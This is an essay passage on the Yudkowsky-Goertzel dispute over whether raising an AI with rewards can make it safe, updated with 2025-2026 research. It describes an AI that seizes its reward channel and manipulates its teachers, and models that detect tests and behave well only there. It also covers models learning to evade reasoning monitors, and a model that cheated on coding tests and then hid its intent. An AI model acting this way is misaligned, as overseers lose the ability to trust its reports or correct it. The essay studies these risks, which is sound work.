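Yudkowsky complained that AI designers could always dismiss his examples by saying that their own systems were different. When he told Hibbard that reinforcement alone would not make an AI Friendly, Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had left out a "temporal credit assignment algorithm", a method for working out which earlier actions led to a reward. Nobody could make that kind of reply about AIXI, because Hutter had defined it completely.

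AIXI considers every computable explanation of its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Its bounded version, AIXI-tl, limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. A list member explained in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)* that it essentially searches all programs up to a given length, evaluates each, and runs the best. This is far too slow for building an AI in practice, but AIXI-tl is defined precisely enough to reason about.

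Yudkowsky therefore asked whether Goertzel would accept a "practice loss" if Yudkowsky could show that Goertzel's plan for teaching morality, applied to AIXI, would wipe out humanity, and that Goertzel had not noticed. Goertzel could continue to work on Novamente, but would have to admit that he was not ready to create a superhuman AI yet. Yudkowsky said he had taken a practice loss himself and had changed his behaviour because of it. He argued that anyone who knows how to build a mental ability can see whether AIXI has it, so if Goertzel could not spot the deadly structure in AIXI, he did not know how to build a safe structure into Novamente.

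Yudkowsky does not say in his reply what the deadly structure is, but the reward channel he discussed on SL4 in January 2005 is an obvious candidate. If teachers reward a young AIXI for kindness, it will be kind as long as kindness is the best way to get rewards. Once it can seize control of the rewards and keep people from interfering, the teachers can't infer from its years of kindness what it will do. Hutter thought that any AI more intelligent than people could manipulate its teachers, though he expected AIXI to resist tampering with its own rewards, much as most people avoid hard drugs.

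This case is closer to Goertzel's plan than the selfish AI is, because he also intended teachers to reward Novamente by hand. But Novamente was not a pure reward maximiser. It had many goals and many processes for choosing between them, and someone would still have to show that such a system would share AIXI's flaw.

Goertzel did not take the test. He said that he had not thought very hard about AIXI, was typing his emails quickly between more urgent tasks, and had to leave in half an hour for a meeting about funding. He argued that what he noticed about AIXI in spare moments was little indication of what his whole team would notice in Novamente, which they understood "far more deeply". Yudkowsky answered that having no time to think about the problem was evidence that Goertzel was not ready, and suggested "I was feeling really tired that day" as a likely epitaph for the human species.

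Goertzel was right that failing at a hurried analysis of somebody else's equations would not prove much about his own project. His claim to know Novamente better is less reassuring, because he later estimated that only about 30% of the design had been implemented by September 2003, seven months after this exchange. The team knew its plans well, but could not yet have seen how a complete Novamente behaved, least of all one that was becoming more intelligent than its teachers.

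### Yudkowsky's unpublished theory

Yudkowsky also made a stronger claim, that AI morality had "no significant probability of going right by accident". Goertzel objected that none of Yudkowsky's published writings showed this, and Yudkowsky agreed. He had drawn the conclusion from an unwritten theory that he thought would take a book to explain. According to this theory, a moral AI has to contain a "critical string" of information too long to arise by chance. An AI that merely left people alive would need a shorter string, but its makers would need just as much theoretical understanding.

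If the string were only 100 bits long, a random process would have about one chance in 10^30 of producing it. But Goertzel planned to teach the AI, not to choose bits at random. Yudkowsky accepted that programmers could transfer the string from living people, and Goertzel's teaching was an attempt to do something like that. The theory, as Yudkowsky described it here, does not show how much of human morality an informal upbringing could transfer.

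Yudkowsky asked Goertzel to treat him as a distant expert, someone whose full reasoning is too long to follow but whose simpler results others can check. One such result was a task that people can do and AIXI-tl cannot, which was to cooperate with an exact copy of oneself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Yudkowsky argued that AIXI-tl would betray its copy because it could not recognise that the copy would make the same choice.

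Others on the list could examine this concrete claim. But even if it was right, it gave Goertzel little reason to believe a claim about how much information human morality contains. Yudkowsky acknowledged that people dealing with a distant expert also have to consider whether the expert is fooling them.

### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel returned to the question of probability on 29 October 2010, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. People had been leaving comments on his blog to the effect that building AGI without a proof of Friendliness was equivalent to killing everyone. He wrote that he had never seen a clear argument for this and had to construct one himself. In the longer text published by IEET, a futurist think tank, the argument has four premises:

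- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could quickly lose its respect for them.
- A hard takeoff, a very fast rise to superhuman intelligence, is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level.
- Unless the AI has a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff will very probably produce one that does not respect people's right to exist.

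Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible and doubted the others. He thought human values were fairly robust because they had already changed a great deal over time and taken many forms. He did not know how to estimate the chance of a hard takeoff, or of a good outcome if one occurred. He repeated his 2003 objection that showing something is possible is very different from showing it is likely. As in October 2000, he was much more worried about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for destruction.

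The economist Robin Hanson, responding in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, was also sceptical of Friendly AI but less confident that human values would last. He thought uncontrolled competition would inevitably produce creatures with different values. He found this acceptable because people's values have also drifted from their ancestors'.

Goertzel's essay gave a fuller version of the plan that Yudkowsky had summarised. Researchers would build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot maids, and study their ethics as well as their intelligence. They would then develop a theory from the results. After that, humanity would decide whether to create a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to protect people from dangerous technology.

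This plan is better than the 2003 one because it puts a theory, and a possible pause, before the superhuman AI. But the theory would come from studying AIs too weak to do much harm, and the selfish AI is an example of how such AIs could mislead the people studying them. None of the four premises covers that case, so a reader could reject the Scary Idea for all of Goertzel's reasons and still worry about silent failure.

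### The dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser

Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's executive director, debated Goertzel in writing in early 2012. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Goertzel recalled a class he had helped teach at Rutgers University in 2010. Anna Salamon of the institute told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When Goertzel asked why, she said that a mind picked at random would almost certainly be unfriendly.

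Goertzel answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted people to build an AI with a Friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like design, raise it in a caring way, and bring it into society. By his account, Salamon then argued only that there was some risk and the stakes were high. Goertzel asked the institute to give up the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition.

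Muehlhauser conceded that the idea was "a commonly held view" at the institute and that nobody had published an argument for it that was clear and formal enough to satisfy him. He planned to write up the arguments for whatever he ended up believing. This was a substantial concession, nine years after Yudkowsky had appealed to his unpublished theory. Goertzel was also right that the odds for a random mind are a poor guide to the odds for one that people design and teach. But the programmer of the selfish AI of 2003 had also designed it on purpose and raised it carefully.

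The two men then discussed whether a very intelligent AI could have a foolish goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Goertzel replied that in practice an AI's level of intelligence affects which goals it is likely to have, which he called the "Interdependency Thesis". He thought a superintelligence built to calculate the digits of pi would probably end up with some "less idiotic goal". Muehlhauser did not see why an AI would decide that its own final goal was stupid and change it.

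Goertzel had admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this. Even if he was right, a less idiotic goal might not be good for people. In January 2001, he himself had expected advanced AIs to find other AIs more interesting than humans.

At the end of the dialogue, Goertzel applied the same standard to himself. He had a strong intuition that OpenCog, an open-source AGI project based on Novamente's code, would turn out benevolent "if raised properly", but he could fully defend only the claim that it might. "In my case just like yours, reason is far weaker than intuition," he told Muehlhauser. He added that in a democratic society people need much less confidence to try something than to stop somebody else from trying it. That is true of most projects, but it is a poor rule for one whose failure would kill people who never agreed to the attempt. OpenCog was perhaps half implemented at the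 time, so Goertzel did not yet have an AGI to raise.

### The 2025 book and Goertzel's reply

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warned about superintelligence built with anything like current methods. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the book's website, says their case does not depend on a demand for "safety proofs" or on a small chance of disaster. It compares AI to a car heading for a cliff, not a car with faulty seatbelts.

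This position avoids Goertzel's objection that provably safe AGI may be impossible, but Yudkowsky and Soares then have to show that disaster is the predictable result. MIRI's *agi ruin* bases the danger on three claims:

- AIs are not automatically nice, because intelligence can in principle serve almost any goal.
- Deep technical obstacles prevent people from giving a superhuman AI the right goals.
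- An AI can harm people in pursuit of its goals without hating them.

Goertzel already accepted the first claim in theory. The argument against a plan to raise an AI well therefore depends mostly on the second claim, that people do not know how to give an AI the goals they intend.

Goertzel had published his reply by 1 October 2025, when Clark (2025) recommended it to another mailing list in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*. In that reply, *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel wrote that most of the book's arguments were old, as was the crux of his response. He recalled that Yudkowsky had visited Webmind in 2000 to persuade its staff to consider stopping, or at least to think hard about safety. During the visit, Yudkowsky also showed him Flare, a programming language Yudkowsky was developing to create AGI.

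Goertzel again rejected the random mind and said that people would instead create "mind children" that began with some version of human values. He also argued that intelligence and compassion tend to go together. Mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and show more warmth, and humans can empathise with a wider range of creatures than most other mammals. But mammals also evolved to care for their young, and humans evolved in groups that depended on cooperation. An AI would not share that history, so the comparison does not show that intelligence alone would make it compassionate.

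He proposed designing AIs for self-reflection and moral agency, giving them beneficial work such as education and health care, and spreading control among many people. He said these steps would improve the odds of a good outcome but that nothing could guarantee one. As in 2003, he did not say how the people raising an AI would notice in time that its upbringing had failed.

Other critics thought that Yudkowsky and Soares had more left to prove. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the book offers little evidence for the claim in its title. They run an AI company, Mechanize, so they have an interest in the answer, but evidence is hard to find if a dangerous AI behaves well until nobody can stop it. Good behaviour would then be consistent with both Yudkowsky's fears and Goertzel's hopes. A useful test would have to examine something the two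 men predict differently, such as how an AI behaves when it believes nobody is watching.

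## Observation: what the systems built since show

Some of the two men's predictions can now be checked. In October 2000, Yudkowsky thought he expected AI to improve much faster than Goertzel did. On 23 May 2003, in a passage that Hibbard quoted on the list three days later, Goertzel told SL4 that the main division was over takeoff speed. People who believed in a hard takeoff thought a radical insight in AI design might set it off, while those who believed in a soft takeoff expected true AI to arrive gradually, leaving time for safeguards such as government regulation and peer review. Goertzel placed himself somewhere in between, expecting "a semi-hard takeoff, which doesn't really bring much reassurance".

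Hibbard replied that the first intelligent machines could be decades away, and that years or decades more would pass before the Singularity. Yudkowsky had told the Extropians list on 22 January 2002 that the Singularity would come between 2005 and 2020, and more likely between 2008 and 2015. Hibbard's timing has held up better, but a good guess about when AI would arrive is weak evidence of how fast it will improve afterwards.

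### Language before code

In an SL4 thread called "Seed AI", the two men disagreed more sharply about what an AI would learn first. On 23 June 2002 Goertzel wrote that an AI would understand human knowledge "well before" it could drastically rewrite its own source code. He pointed out that most people can talk but can't program. Conversation takes broad knowledge and mostly simple thinking, while programs are full of complicated logic that is rare in speech.

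In the same message, Goertzel quoted Yudkowsky, who found this "extremely odd". Yudkowsky expected an AI to understand code long before human language, because it could experiment on code quickly and find its own solutions. He considered human language "located in another galaxy by comparison", because words refer to an outside world and to concepts suited to human senses.

They also disagreed about how an AI would learn ways of thinking. Goertzel expected it to absorb many of them from people without anyone stating them, as mathematicians learn which strategies work by reading other people's proofs and programmers learn from other people's code. Yudkowsky asked what algorithm would do this, and predicted that "nothing will happen" if Goertzel did not know in advance how it would work. Goertzel answered that Novamente's general mechanism for learning procedures would do it.

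Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, now provide a test of both predictions. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a neural network learns to predict text. For each passage, the network gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the training program adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the piece that came next. The error, or "loss", is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct piece. A correct piece given a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one given a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51.

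The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful and honest, among other things.

As Goertzel expected, language models could hold a conversation before they could do much useful research on AI. He was also right that a system could learn habits of proof and programming from human examples. But he expected this to happen as people and the AI solved problems together, whereas pretraining mostly uses text that people wrote for each other. Yudkowsky's argument about quick experiments fits the second stage of training better, since a computer can run a program and score the result thousands of times.

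Once models could program, they improved quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which an AI is given the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

### What became of Goertzel's systems

Goertzel's own projects did not get far enough to test his plan for raising an AI. *AI Coming to a Computer Near You in 2014!* (2006), a blog post, gave a secondhand account of Novamente's schedule. The company aimed to have an "infant" AI in a simulated world by 2007 and the equivalent of a young child by 2009, and it expected human-level AI in six years if properly funded. Goertzel gave a talk in 2006 called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The New Atlantis (2009) reported that at the Singularity Summit three years later, he said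 he had seven years left, though the original ten had assumed that people "really tried".

Goertzel has said that all his forecasts assumed adequate funding, which Novamente never received. That is a fair defence of the dates, but the plan still has no results. In 2008 some of Novamente's code became the basis of OpenCog, which was still unfinished in 2012. In the 2020s he and his colleagues began to rewrite OpenCog as a new system, Hyperon. No published experiment appears to show any of these systems learning ethics from its teachers and then keeping those ethics while substantially rewriting its own code.

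The closest thing to a test has come from companies whose systems are designed differently from Novamente. They train language models partly by rewarding behaviour they approve of, as Goertzel planned for teachers to do with Novamente, but on a scale he could not afford.

### How fast AI is improving itself

On 27 February 2002, Yudkowsky distinguished on SL4 between "weak" and "strong" self-improvement, which helps in judging whether today's systems are improving themselves in the sense he feared. In weak self-improvement, a process of fixed power keeps adding to a store of useful material. Human culture grows this way, because new knowledge makes further knowledge easier to find but does not change the brain's hardware. In strong self-improvement, the process making the improvements also becomes more powerful. He warned against using the pace of weak self-improvement to predict strong self-improvement.

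Pretraining alone is the weak kind, since a fixed method adds knowledge to a network. It becomes more like the strong kind when models help to design their successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tracks how much of the company's research its Claude models do. It estimates that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026) put "leads" in quotation marks in the title *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Some caution is reasonable, since Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models and people still supervised the work.

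METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how this help affected the pace of progress. Its team studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

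The estimate also depends on which models METR counts. It falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

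One of those other causes may be reinforcement learning. Commenting on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of notes, nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced "reasoning" models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. AI agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only once, in late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it studied, and also linked faster progress to reasoning models. This explanation fits the start of Anthropic's acceleration well, but it does not rule out a growing contribution from AI since then.

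A similar question arises from the losses OpenAI published in November 2026 for 13 models, measured on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Perplexity, e raised to the power of the loss, can be thought of as the number of equally likely options that would leave the model as uncertain. It fell by about 2% a year at the earlier rate and about 14% a year at the later one.

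In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offered a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming together at once. If gw is right, the steep fall comes partly from a backlog of research and should slow down. A few months of data are not yet enough to distinguish this from a lasting change.

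So far, AI has developed more like the gradual growth that Yudkowsky attributed to Goertzel in 2000 than like a hard takeoff. Companies have built these systems over years and sold them to customers along the way. But a gradual start can still lead to a fast takeoff later, which may be why Goertzel took so little comfort in his "semi-hard" forecast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound is very uncertain, since a doubling of speed does not show that further doublings will follow.

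Developers have begun to discuss the kind of safeguards Goertzel thought a soft takeoff would allow. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and wait at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. A company could therefore stay under a loss limit and still build a much stronger model.

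No AI has yet rewritten itself into a superintelligence, so nobody has observed whether goals survive that process. In June 2026, Anthropic raised the concern that in full self-improvement, rare cases of misalignment might compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. This is close to the goal drift that Goertzel described in 2002, though Anthropic was describing a scenario and had not measured it.

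### Whether good behaviour reveals a model's goals

Language models have neither the goal node that an operator could adjust in Goertzel's Novamente nor the supergoal from which other goals got their value in Yudkowsky's design. Any goals they have are spread through the numbers that training produced, and researchers mostly have to infer them from behaviour. The models are therefore a poor test of either design, but they are useful for examining the question from 2003 of whether teachers can tell what they have taught.

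Yudkowsky's silent failure could happen, for example, if the AI recognises when people are testing it. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in METR's *Notes*, had AI agents examine 19 tests of whether models behave well and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a test's surroundings looked fake or the task looked like bait.

A good test result is less informative if the AI can recognise tests, although recognising a test is not the same as behaving better in it. In the earlier invented example, a dangerous AI has a 5% chance of failing each test, and 50 passes lower the probability of danger from 50% to about 7%. If that AI recognises four tests out of five and always behaves well in those, its chance of failing falls to 1% per test, and 50 passes lower the probability of danger only to about 38%. A model that has learned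 to expect tests might also mistake a real system for a test and do damage there without trying to deceive its makers.

Researchers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. In August 2025, Cheng and Kwa of METR found that leading models struggled to hide what they were doing from a second AI that monitored their reasoning. Two months later, Cheng, Kwa and Parikh reported that small models could learn to evade larger monitors while secretly working on a second task (METR's *Notes* also summarise the experiment). Harder secret tasks were easier to detect, which is mildly good news for Goertzel, since an AI planning something complicated might give itself away. But the experiment also shows that training can teach a model to hide.

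In April 2026, METR tested how easily training changes a model's control over its written reasoning. It gave four reasoning models a small amount of extra training in following instructions about what to write in their reasoning. On tasks unlike those in the training, their average success rate about tripled, from 2.9% to 8.8%, though they still had little control over what they wrote.

Researchers at OpenAI had produced a more direct example in March 2025. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues trained a reasoning model on programming tasks, where it sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model that read its reasoning could often catch this, because the first model wrote openly about its plans. The researchers then penalised reasoning that revealed such plans. Under enough of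 this pressure, the model kept cheating but learned to hide its intent. The researchers advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's written reasoning.

This is the best evidence here for Yudkowsky's side of the 2003 argument. The trainers rewarded what looked like better behaviour and partly got better concealment. The researchers could see the cheating because they checked what the model did as well as what it wrote about its plans. A teacher who relied on the model's own account would have seen only the improvement. The result does not show that the model had a hidden long-term goal or understood that it was deceiving anyone. Goertzel could also point out that the researchers learned this by experimenting on a model they could still correct, as he had expected people to do.
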